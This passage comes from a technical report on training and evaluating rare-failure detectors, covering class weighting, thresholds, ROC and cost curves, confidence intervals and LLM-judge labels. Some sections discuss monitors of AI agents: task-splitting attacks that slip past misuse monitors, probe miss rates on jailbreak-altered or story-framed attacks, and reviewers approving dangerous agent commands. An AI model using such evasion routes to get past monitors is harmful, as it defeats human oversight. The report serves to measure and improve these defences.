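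The theory is that once a network has separated its training cases, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its scores more extreme. The loss then comes almost entirely from the cases nearest the boundary. For linear models, earlier work proved that the boundary moves towards the position with the widest possible margin, which depends only on where the cases lie and not on their weights.

A simplified calculation of our own shows why the weight fades. Suppose the nearest failure is at distance a from the boundary and the nearest non-failure at distance b, and let s be how steeply the score changes with distance. When s is large, the losses on these two cases are about ωe^(−sa) and e^(−sb). Training moves the boundary until the losses balance, so

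a − b = (ln ω)/s.

If the gap between the two cases is 1, a weight of 256 moves the boundary off-centre by 14% of the gap when s = 20, but by only 1.4% when s = 200. Training keeps increasing s, so the weight gradually stops mattering. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

This also helps explain why L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restored some of the weight's effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The penalty stops s from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit s, and it restored none of the effect. But with L2 regularisation, how much the weight matters depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning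 on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the weight's effect faded. L2 regularisation restored it when the two classes were equally common, but not when one was rare, as failures usually are.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights can help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, the unweighted network takes √R times as long to learn its last distinction as its first, where R is the ratio of examples in a common class to examples in a rare one. With suitable weights, it takes at most 1.41 times as long, but both versions end up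 in the same state.

That result applies only partly to a failure detector. The delay is between learning one distinction and learning another, so it doesn't arise in a detector with two classes, which has only one distinction to learn. The finding that the end state is identical still applies.

### Building the adjustment into the scores

One alternative to weights is logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020. A logit is the raw score that a network gives each class before converting the scores to probabilities. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to derive the method, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's logit. This removes the effect of prevalence and leaves only the evidence in the observation.

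In a detector with two classes, adjusting the logit for prevalence after training is the same as moving the threshold. The detector then raises an alarm when the probability of failure is at least the prevalence, which is the rule for equal weights on the two error rates. To minimise expected cost instead, the operator should add ln r to the original failure logit, without the prevalence adjustment. Logit adjustment is more useful with many classes, where no single threshold can correct for the imbalance. In *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), for example, the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five.

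Logit adjustment relies on two assumptions. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states that the examples in each class must look the same in use as in training. According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), the adjusted probabilities are unbiased only if the unadjusted ones are calibrated. Large networks are often overconfident, so an operator may do better by finding the threshold experimentally.

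A developer can also put the adjustment inside the training loss. The network then has to give failures higher scores to reach the same loss, and an ideal model learns the logarithm of the likelihood ratio directly. But the effect of this adjustment can also fade in a network that has separated its training data. The loss on a case far from the boundary is about e^(−score), so adding a constant to the score multiplies the loss by a constant, as a weight does.

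If the loss instead multiplies the score for failures by one half, the two losses balance when a/2 = b, so the boundary is twice as far from the nearest failure as from the nearest non-failure, however large s becomes. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proposes a "vector-scaling" loss that combines both kinds of adjustment and reports that it beats existing methods on standard imbalanced data sets.

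### Small detectors on top of large models

Many detectors are small classifiers that read the internal activations of a large model, like the Gemini probes in the first section. The developer trains only the classifier, often on few failures, so it may not be able to separate its training data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study the similar case of retraining only a network's last layer in *Thumb on the Scale*, and find that weighting errors still works there.

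Their aim is to make the two error rates equal. With unlimited data, the right weight is (1 − π)/π, the number of non-failures per failure. With limited data it has to be larger:

ω = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

where δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training cases. With a prevalence of 20% and five cases per input, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. The formula requires δ to be below 2π, so the number of failures must be more than half the number of inputs. Otherwise, no weight makes the error rates equal.

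Stromberg and colleagues derive the formula for squared error and normally distributed data, then test it on photographs. When they retrained on only 20 examples to classify celebrities' hair, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst error rate than the usual weight. To get good predictions, they had to count only the few combinations of inputs that carried nearly all the variation, three in this case.

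They don't compare weighting with moving the threshold, but we can do so using their formulas. In their synthetic example, which has the 20% prevalence and five cases per input used above, we calculate a miss rate of 9.4% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% without weights. With the best weight, both rates are 5.5%. Training without weights and then moving the threshold brings both to 4.2%. Weighting does worse because it makes the result depend heavily on a few failures, so the coefficients are less accurate. The example favours moving the threshold, since failures and non-failures have the same spread and the ideal direction of the boundary is the same for any cost ratio. It also assumes that the operator knows exactly where to put the threshold.

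### Weighted scores are not probabilities

If a weight works as intended, the model's outputs are no longer calibrated. In the toy problem with a weight of 7, an ideal model's average output is 31%, although only 12.5% of cases fail. This matters if people read the outputs as probabilities, or if the operator wants different thresholds for cases with different costs, but not if the alarm rule is fixed.

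For an ideal model, dividing the odds by ω recovers the true probability:

p = q/(q + ω(1 − q)).

An output of 50% becomes 12.5%, as it should. If the developer kept only one non-failure in seven instead of using a weight, the same formula applies with ω = 7. Real models seldom follow this formula exactly, so it is safer to recalibrate on separate labelled data with the natural prevalence of failures. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies, and isotonic regression by fitting a rising series of steps.

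*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measures how much resampling harms calibration in ensembles of decision trees on five data sets. Discarding non-failures did about ten times as much harm as SMOTE, which creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones. In every case measured, a single recalibration step brought the calibration error back to roughly its original level.

Weighting barely changed calibration in these tests, with the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rising from 0.052 to 0.058. The paper recommends weighting partly for this reason. But the small change also suggests that weighting had little effect on which cases were flagged, because a threshold of 0.5 on calibrated outputs still flags only cases that are more likely than not to fail. Weighting might have had little effect because large trees can separate their training data much as large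 networks do. However, the average over data sets could hide bigger changes in some of them.

### Choosing between them for a given detector

Moving the threshold requires no retraining, so the operator can do it again whenever costs or prevalence change. Each new weighting normally requires training another model. Bach and colleagues found a method for support vector machines that computes the results for a whole range of weights in about the time of one training run, but most detectors have no such method.

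Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested whether weighting errors in training adds anything once the threshold is tuned. The test covered 45 classification tasks, 30 of them synthetic, and measured F1, which combines alarm precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. Tuning only the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and tuning it after weighted training raised it by 0.055. The second average leaves out neural networks, because the software didn't support weights for them. For the three model types that had both treatments, we calculate an average gain of 0.067 from the threshold alone, compared with 0.055 when weights were added, so the weights made the average result slightly worse. However, F1 doesn't reflect any particular cost ratio, and an average can't rule out gains for individual detectors.

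A developer can test this with a fairly small experiment. They would train the detector without a weight, with a weight equal to the cost ratio, and with one or two weights in between, using the planned training length and several random starting points for each. They would then compare the models on labelled cases not used to train any of them.

If the weight ω acts like a change in the threshold, it should raise the log-odds of every case by about ln ω, which is 1.95 for a weight of 7. The developer then needs only one model with an adjustable threshold. If changing the weight alters the log-odds and the share of cases with alarms no more than changing the random starting point does, the weight's effect has faded, and the developer should rely on the threshold or change the loss.

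If the weighted model ranks the cases differently, it has learned a different boundary, which may be better or worse. To test this, one can choose the threshold that minimizes each model's cost on one set of labelled cases, then compare the models' costs on another. Comparing them at a threshold of 0.5 would be misleading, because a weighted model could have a lower cost just because 0.5 suits it better. Bach and colleagues switched to a retuned classifier only when its advantage was statistically significant, which is a sensible precaution when there are few failures to test on.

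## How is the trade-off curve estimated from data?

A developer estimates a trade-off curve by running the detector on labelled cases held out from training and counting its misses and false alarms at many settings. The settings can be different thresholds for one trained detector, or different training weights. Each point is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong if the data contain few failures, the developer picks the threshold after seeing the results, or some labels are wrong.

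### Sweeping the threshold

The cheapest procedure needs only one trained detector:

1. Run the detector on every held-out case, and record the score and the true label.
2. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Start with the threshold above the highest score, so that there are no alarms. The miss rate is then 100% and the false-alarm rate 0%.
4. Lower the threshold past one case at a time, taking tied cases together. Each failure lowers the miss rate by one divided by the number of failures. Each non-failure raises the false-alarm rate by one divided by the number of non-failures.

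The table shows this for a made-up set of four failures and five non-failures.

| Threshold | Case added | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | failure | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | failure | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | non-failure | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | failure | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | non-failure | 25% | 40% |
| 0.4 | non-failure | 25% | 60% |
| 0.3 | failure | 0% | 60% |
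| 0.2 | non-failure | 0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | non-failure | 0% | 100% |

A flight or a conversation has many scores, but the detector raises at least one alarm if and only if the highest score crosses the threshold. The developer can therefore sort whole episodes by their highest score.

Some detectors can't reach every part of the curve. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested language models that monitor AI agents for misuse and rate how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10. In one test, a monitor gave its top score to 63% of the harmless runs, so its false-alarm rate was at least 63% at any threshold low enough to raise alarms.

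### Retraining over a range of weights

The other procedure trains a new detector for each point:

1. Choose a range of weights on missed failures, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to somewhat more than the cost ratio.
2. Train several detectors with each weight, from different random starting points.
3. Run them all on the same held-out cases with the same threshold, usually 50%, and plot each detector's two error rates.
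4. Drop any detector that another one beats on both rates.

Training a separate model for each error weight takes far more computing than sweeping one model's threshold, and the points scatter because training is partly random. In a large network where the weight's effect has faded, the points may also be too close together to show much of a curve. But with a simple model, changing the weight may produce combinations of error rates that no threshold on the unweighted model can. A developer who has trained all these models can also sweep the threshold of each one.

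With many candidates, the best result on the held-out cases is partly luck, so the developer needs fresh cases to measure the winner.

### The convex hull

The ROC curve shows the same points with the detection rate on the vertical axis. The upper edge of their convex hull is the path of a string pulled tight over the points from the bottom-left corner of the graph to the top-right. In the example, this edge bends at the points for thresholds 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and passes above the point for 0.5.

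A detector can reach any point on the string by choosing at random between two thresholds. Suppose it tosses a coin for each case and uses a threshold of 0.6 for heads and 0.3 for tails. Its false-alarm rate is then 40%, the average of 20% and 60%, and its miss rate is 12.5%, the average of 25% and 0%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has the same false-alarm rate but twice the miss rate. Choosing at random between two separately trained detectors works the same way.

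Randomising helps an operator who has a fixed limit on one error rate, but not one who wants the lowest expected cost, because the expected cost changes steadily along the line between two points and so is lowest at one end. With the mix of cases in the table, a threshold of 0.8 has the lowest expected cost for cost ratios below 1, 0.6 for ratios between 1 and 2, and 0.3 for higher ratios. A threshold of 0.5 is never best, though in a sample this small one different case could change that. The hull is also generally optimistic, because it connects the points where the detector did well by chance.

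### What the area under the curve hides

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) reduces the curve to one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, although overlap between failures and non-failures may keep even the best possible detector below 1. In the example, the failure scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs of a failure and a non-failure, so AUROC is 0.8.

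*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUROC also equals one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each true failure's score in turn. In the example, these rates are 0%, 0%, 20% and 60%, which average 20%.

AUROC depends on neither costs nor prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing detectors before anyone knows where they will run. But it includes thresholds that an operator would never use. For the two linear classifiers in the previous section, we calculate an AUROC of 0.97 for the unweighted classifier and 0.96 for the weighted one. Yet the weighted classifier is better for an operator who can accept a miss rate of only 1%, because its false-alarm rate is then 28% instead of 36%.

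McDermott and colleagues show that rarity of failures alone is no reason to prefer the area under the precision–recall curve to AUROC, although many papers recommend it when failures are rare. The precision–recall curve plots alarm precision against the detection rate. The two areas differ in how heavily they penalise each ranking mistake. AUROC improves by the same amount whenever a failure swaps places with a non-failure ranked just above it, whereas the precision–recall area improves more if the swap is near the top of the ranking.

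In the example, swapping the cases at 0.7 and 0.6 raises AUROC by 0.05, and so does swapping those at 0.4 and 0.3. The precision–recall area, computed as average precision, rises by 0.06 for the higher pair but only 0.02 for the lower one. An operator who must catch every failure would prefer to swap the lower pair, because that reduces the number of false alarms raised in catching all four failures from three to two, while swapping the higher pair leaves it at three. McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses are very harmful, a measure should favour fixing mistakes at low scores, however rare the failures are.

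### Partial areas and cost curves

The partial area under the ROC curve covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates, such as those up to 5%. It suits an operator with a firm limit on false alarms, but it still does not account for the cost ratio.

Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte proposed in 2000, show costs directly. The horizontal axis is λ, the weight on the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. The section on alarm rules gives the formula that links λ to the cost ratio and the prevalence.

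Each operating point becomes a straight line on this graph, running from its miss rate at λ = 0 to its false-alarm rate at λ = 1. For any λ, the best operating point is the one with the lowest line. The lower edge of all the lines contains the same information as the convex hull, but an operator can read off from it how much a better detector would save.

For example, the detector in the first section has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its line runs from 0.2 to 0.1. Never raising an alarm gives a line from 1 to 0, and always raising one gives a line from 0 to 1. The detector's line is the lowest of the three when λ is between 0.18 and 0.89. At a prevalence of 5%, these values correspond to cost ratios of 85.5 and 2.4, the same limits as in the first section.

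### Limits on precision and capacity

Some constraints are hard to express as a cost ratio. Nurses may ignore a system if most of its alarms are false, and they can visit only so many patients. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, show that limits on precision and on the number of alarms are both straight lines on the ROC graph. For an alarm precision of at least α, a detector needs

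detection rate ≥ α(1 − π)/((1 − α)π) × false-alarm rate.

They cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, in which the median answer asked for a precision of at least 28.5%. At a prevalence of 5%, the detection rate must then be at least 7.6 times the false-alarm rate. The detector in the first section just passes, because its detection rate is eight times its false-alarm rate. If staff can handle at most κ alarms among N cases, the detector also needs

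π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate ≤ κ/N.

The same detector raises 135 alarms per 1,000 cases, so it would fail if staff could handle only 100.

Ratigan and colleagues propose a measure called the partial volume over the ROC surface (partial VOROS), which uses only operating points that meet both limits. For a given λ, they find the detector's lowest-cost permitted point and calculate what share of the permitted area has a higher cost. They then average this share over a range of λ that covers the plausible costs. The result is 0 for a detector that never raises an alarm and 1 for the best performance that the limits allow.

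Limits on response capacity and precision can change which detector is best. Earlier research on 362,926 hospital stays had concluded that a score called NEWS predicted patients' deterioration better than two rivals, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index. Ratigan and colleagues reanalysed its curves, which cross, and found that NEWS was best if staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was best when the precision requirement was high, and the Rothman Index was best when it was lower.

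They also used partial VOROS to choose among more than 250 curves for predicting deaths in intensive care, then measured the costs on new patients. In one scenario, a miss cost six to nine times as much as a false alarm, precision had to be at least 15%, and up to half of the patients could trigger alarms. Choosing by partial VOROS gave an average cost of 0.261, compared with 0.305 or 0.306 for three other methods. In another scenario, a miss cost 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm, precision had to be at least 50%, and at most a tenth of patients could trigger alarms. Choosing by partial VOROS, partial area or detection rate then gave the same cost, 0.535.

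We calculate that raising an alarm for every patient would have given a cost of only about 0.24 under those stricter limits. The limits therefore more than doubled the cost, as measured by the stated cost ratio. They make sense if staff can't respond to more alarms, or if false alarms do harm that the ratio leaves out, such as staff learning to ignore the system.

### Few failures mean a vague miss rate

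How accurately a test measures the miss rate depends on how many failures it contains, not on its total number of cases. In the first section's example, the detector misses 10 of 50 failures and raises false alarms on 95 of 950 non-failures. The exact 95% confidence interval is 10% to 34% for the miss rate and 8% to 12% for the false-alarm rate. Adding 10,000 non-failures to the test would narrow the interval for the false-alarm rate but leave the one for the miss rate unchanged.

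Exact binomial intervals, also known as Clopper–Pearson intervals, contain the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a one-sided upper limit with 95% confidence, one finds the miss rate u at which so few misses would have only a 5% chance. With no misses in n failures, this means

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A detector that misses none of 20 failures could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 13.9%, and a single miss would raise that limit to 21.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes at least 59 failures with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes at least 299. If one case in 100 is a failure, collecting 299 failures means labelling about 30,000 cases. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors fails here, because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no misses.

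The exact interval assumes that the failures are independent, so 20 images from one crash count as one failure. It also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold without looking at these cases. If the developer instead set it at the lowest score among the 20 failures, the detector would be certain to miss none of them, and the 13.9% limit would not be valid.

### Intervals for one point and bands for the whole curve

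A pointwise interval covers the true error rate at one threshold with, say, 95% confidence. An operator who looks at the whole curve before picking a threshold needs a band that covers the true curve at every threshold at once. If a curve had 20 independent points, each with its own 95% interval, the chance that all 20 intervals contained the true error rates would be 36%. Neighbouring points on a real curve share most of their data, so the chance is higher, but still below 95%.

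The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple band. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated miss rate is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one at every threshold, where n is the number of failures. The same formula applies to the false-alarm rate, with n as the number of non-failures. For 95% confidence in both together, one can set δ to 2.5% for each. With 50 failures and 950 non-failures, the margins are 21 percentage points for the miss rate and 5 for the false-alarm rate. A measured miss rate of 20% could then really be anything up to 41%. Halving the margins takes four times as many cases of each kind.

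The bootstrap is another way to account for the choice of threshold. It draws many samples from the test cases, with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis on each. Pramod and colleagues drew 2,000 samples and chose a new threshold for each, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. One of their monitors detected 78% of harmful runs in the original data, but in 12% of the samples no threshold met the limit. They counted its detection rate as zero in those samples, so its interval extends down to zero. These intervals are still pointwise, so each is valid for one result and not for the whole curve.

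### Alarms that come too late

A curve based on each episode's highest score ignores when that score occurred. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide when language models get stuck in a loop and repeat themselves until they reach their length limit. An alarm before the loop starts would leave time to stop or redirect the model.

Each detector's threshold was set on validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses triggered an alarm, and the detector was then run on new responses. The table shows how four detectors performed on 116 loops by the model Apertus. Two of the detectors are probes that read the model's activations, like the Gemini probes in the first section.

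| Detector | AUROC | Loops with an alarm | Share of these where the alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit reached | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the start |
| Repetition counter | 0.998 | 100% | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe with extra training of the layers below it | 0.998 | 100% | 72% | 232 tokens before |

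The first detector raises an alarm only when the response reaches the length limit. Every looping response reaches it and few healthy ones do, so the AUROC is nearly perfect even though the alarm comes too late to serve as a warning. The repetition counter does little better than alarms raised at random moments, 25% of which came before the loop. On another model, Mistral, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 gave its first alarm before the loop in only 26% of the loops it detected.

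AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by the share of the 256 tokens before each loop that they flagged on test data. Ranking the probes by AUROC on validation data gave a rank correlation of only 0.33 with this test ranking, while ranking them by the share flagged on validation data gave 0.94.

The share of early alarms leaves out failures with no alarm, so it needs to be read together with the detection rate. It also depends on where the failure is said to begin. De Negri and colleagues put the start at the first token of the first pass through the loop, when nothing has repeated yet, so a detector that looks for repeated text has little chance of an early alarm. For robot policies, Podolinsky and colleagues include timing in their summary measure by using the area under an early-detection curve.

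### Thresholds picked on the evaluation data

Scoring monitors on when they raise an alarm also makes results more sensitive to how the developer picks the threshold. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 simulated runs, in some of which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. A monitor earns timing credit on a harmful run if its first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completes the harmful goal.

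For their main results, they used the evaluation data to pick the threshold with the most timing credit among those with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They also tried fixing the threshold beforehand, using only the scores of 58 harmless runs they had set aside. For a monitor that reads the whole conversation but judges only the agent's latest action, this lowered timing credit from 43% to 21% of harmful runs, while the detection rate barely changed, from 94% to 96%. Across 500 such splits and ten monitors, fixing the threshold beforehand lowered timing credit by an average of 12 percentage points and left the average detection rate unchanged.

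Raising the threshold can only lower the detection rate, but it can increase timing credit by removing a premature alarm so that the first alarm falls inside the window. A threshold picked for timing therefore tends to be high, while the threshold picked on the harmless runs is the lowest that seems to meet the false-alarm limit. Pramod and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in rules and not to overfitting. A developer could test this explanation by picking the threshold for timing on a separate set of harmful runs.

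The main results maximise a monitor's detection rate and timing credit separately, so the two published figures can also come from different thresholds, and an operator may not be able to get both at once. How the thresholds were chosen affected which monitor ranked higher. The monitor given the whole conversation scored higher on timing credit than one given only the current message when thresholds were picked on the evaluation data (43% to 33%), but lower on average when they were fixed beforehand (26% to 33%).

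Fixing the threshold beforehand doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate either. The whole-conversation monitor ended up at 13% instead of 10%. This is unsurprising with 58 runs, since six false alarms would be compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 21%.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Labelling by hand is slow, so developers often ask a language model to judge which cases are failures. De Negri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 find the loops, and human reviewers then checked its work. They agreed with 97% to 99% of its loop labels, but kept its starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops. A judge can therefore be much less reliable about when a failure began than about whether it happened.

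Even a fairly accurate judge can make the estimated miss rate far too high when failures are rare. Suppose a developer tests the detector from the first section using labels from a judge that recognises 90% of failures but also labels 5% of non-failures as failures. Among 1,000 cases, 50 of them failures, the judge labels an average of 45 failures correctly and 47.5 non-failures incorrectly. The detector raises alarms on 80% of the real failures and 10% of the non-failures, so it flags an average of 40.75 of the 92.5 cases labelled as failures. Its estimated miss rate is therefore 56%, although the true rate is 20%. The estimated false-alarm rate is 10.4%, close to the true rate of 10%.

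Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for such errors in a related task, testing whether a model's overall failure rate is below a limit. If the true failure rate is R, the share of cases that the judge labels as failures is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R,

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own detection and false-alarm rates. A limit of 10% on the true rate becomes a limit of 5% + 85% × 10% = 13.5% on the judged rate. Without this correction, a model that fails 8% of the time would seem to break the 10% limit, because the judge would report 11.8%.

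The same equation can correct a detector's miss rate if one solves it twice, for all cases and for those with alarms:

failures among all cases = (92.5 − 0.05 × 1,000)/0.85 = 50

failures among alarms = (40.75 − 0.05 × 135)/0.85 = 40.

The detector catches 40 of 50 failures, so the corrected miss rate is 20%. This extension is ours, and it assumes that the judge makes errors equally often whether or not the detector raised an alarm. But if the detector and the judge are similar language models, they may well miss the same failures. If the five failures that the judge misses were all among the ten that the detector misses, the corrected miss rate would be 11%, about half the true rate. Having people label random samples of cases with and without alarms would reveal the problem.

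The judge's error rates are estimates, so Feng and colleagues lower the limit on the judged failure rate to allow for their uncertainty. Suppose people label 500 cases, 40 of them failures, and the judge flags 36 of the 40 failures and 23 of the 460 non-failures. The judge then labels 10,000 further cases. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, the judged rate must be below 11.7% instead of 13.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of 7.9%. With only the 500 human labels and the same kind of approximation, the observed failure rate would have to be below 7.8%. The judge's 10,000 labels add almost nothing, mainly because its false-alarm rate is estimated from only 23 false alarms. A better judge or more human labels would help more than additional judged cases.

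The 95% confidence is approximate because the theorem of Feng and colleagues allows an extra error that shrinks only as the numbers of labels grow, although they describe their method as controlling errors in finite samples. They suggest exact binomial confidence limits as a future improvement for very small labelled sets and rare failures. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, an existing method that uses the judge's labels without modelling its error rates, was usually better than theirs at recognising models that met the limit.

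## How are the costs set when failures are rare?

Operators seldom know how much harm a missed failure would do, so they usually set the cost ratio r indirectly. They limit how many alarms people have to review, weight the two error rates, or fix the share of traffic a detector may flag. Each choice implies a value of r that depends heavily on how common failures are.

### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

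Alarm precision follows from the prevalence π and the two error rates:

PPV = π(1 − FNR) / (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a failure, and a detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million cases contain 100 failures, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 999,900 non-failures. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, so its precision is about 0.9%, and there are about 111 false alarms for each failure caught.

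Catching more failures barely improves precision. With no misses, precision would still be only 1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. Precision can never exceed the prevalence divided by the share of cases flagged, which is a useful check when a developer publishes only the share flagged. For example, if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a filter flags 0.05% of traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues report for theirs, at most 20% of what it flags can be harmful.

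### What a review budget implies

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, assumes that a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, which costs $0.42 at $50 an hour. At that speed, reviewing the 10,089 alarms takes 84 hours, or 56 minutes for each failure caught.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands. Each tester received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers recognised only 5% of the failures that our detector flagged, they would stop 4.5% of all failures instead of 90%. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was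 measuring, and they weren't working on their own code, so trained reviewers may do much better.

An operator with limited staff has to raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable. This choice implies a cost ratio r, because at the best threshold, catching one more failure adds r false alarms. The table shows the ratios we calculated for three budgets. We assumed that scores for failures and non-failures follow normal curves with equal spread, far enough apart to give the error rates above.

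| Alarms per million cases | Hours of review | Miss rate | Alarm precision | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,089 | 84 | 10% | 0.9% | 1,520 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 15% | 1.7% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31% | 6.9% | 90 |

The implied ratio in the first row is far above the average of 111 false alarms per failure caught, because the last alarms added are the least likely to be correct. At $0.42 per false alarm, the budget in the first row makes sense if a miss costs about $640, and the budget in the last row makes sense if a miss costs about $38. An operator who pays for only eight hours of review but thinks a miss costs thousands of dollars should hire more reviewers.

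### Correcting scores for a different prevalence

Developers often train detectors on data with many more failures than occur in use, because a natural sample would contain too few to learn from. The scores are then too high. In terms of the two prevalences, the correction from the section on alarm rules is

odds in use = odds from the score × (π₂/(1 − π₂)) / (π₁/(1 − π₁)),

where π₁ is the prevalence in training and π₂ the prevalence in use. Suppose a detector learned from data in which half of the cases were failures, and gives a case a score of 0.9. The odds from the score are 9 to 1. If only 1% of cases fail in use, the correction divides the odds by 99, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. With one failure in 10,000, the same score means only 0.09%.

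An operator can also correct the threshold instead of the scores. If r = 19, the operator should raise an alarm when the true probability of failure is at least 5%. On the uncorrected scores, that threshold is 0.84 if 1% of cases fail and 0.998 if one in 10,000 does. At the lower rate, a small error in a score near 1 can change the decision, because a score of 0.99 means a 1% probability of failure and a score of 0.999 means 9%.

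The operator also has to know the prevalence of failures in use, and can't work it out by counting alarms when failures are rare. The detector in our example flags 1.0089% of cases, which implies one failure in 10,000 if the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, but more than two in 10,000 if it is 0.99%. No realistic test measures a false-alarm rate that precisely, so the operator needs people to label a random sample, ideally with extra cases that the detector scored high.

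If non-failures look different in use, the correction no longer works. In one of Munigety's tests, rewording the input sentences raised a detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%, which would quadruple the number of false alarms per failure caught. A second detector can check for such changes, but it also makes errors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such monitors on four safety classifiers. The monitors detected 91.5% of the changes and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the control streams, where nothing had changed.

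### The weights behind Google's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's Gemini probes detect cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues choose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on several sets of cases. The weights are 5 for each miss rate, 2 for each false-alarm rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks, and 50 for each false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. They want almost no alarms on ordinary requests but accept occasional ones on harmless security questions.

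The validation cases used to choose the threshold come from only two sets, short ordinary requests and short attack requests, so the threshold depends only on the weights of 50 and 5. The weight of 2 affects only the test score that ranks the classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after finding extremely high miss rates, and published both sets of results. The table compares the two sets for the type of probe they selected for further work.

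| Test cases | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rates** | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary requests with very long attachments | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **Miss rates** | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attack requests with very long attachments | 3.03% | 9.96% |
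| Conversations that turn into attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attack requests altered with known tricks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The higher weight on misses roughly halves the miss rate on short attack requests and more than triples the false-alarm rate on ordinary ones. Some of the other differences rest on few cases. All the published false-alarm rates for harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the drop from 11.48% to 1.64% is from seven false alarms to one.

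Weights of 50 and 5 seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they are weights on rates. The conversion from the section on alarm rules gives

r = (5/50) × (1 − π)/π.

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, r is about 1,000, so the weights make a single miss count 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm. The earlier weights imply a ratio of 200. In a million requests that include 100 short attacks, the detector with the higher weight on misses catches about eight more attacks and raises about 4,900 more false alarms. That is about 600 false alarms per extra attack caught, which is between the two ratios, as it should be.

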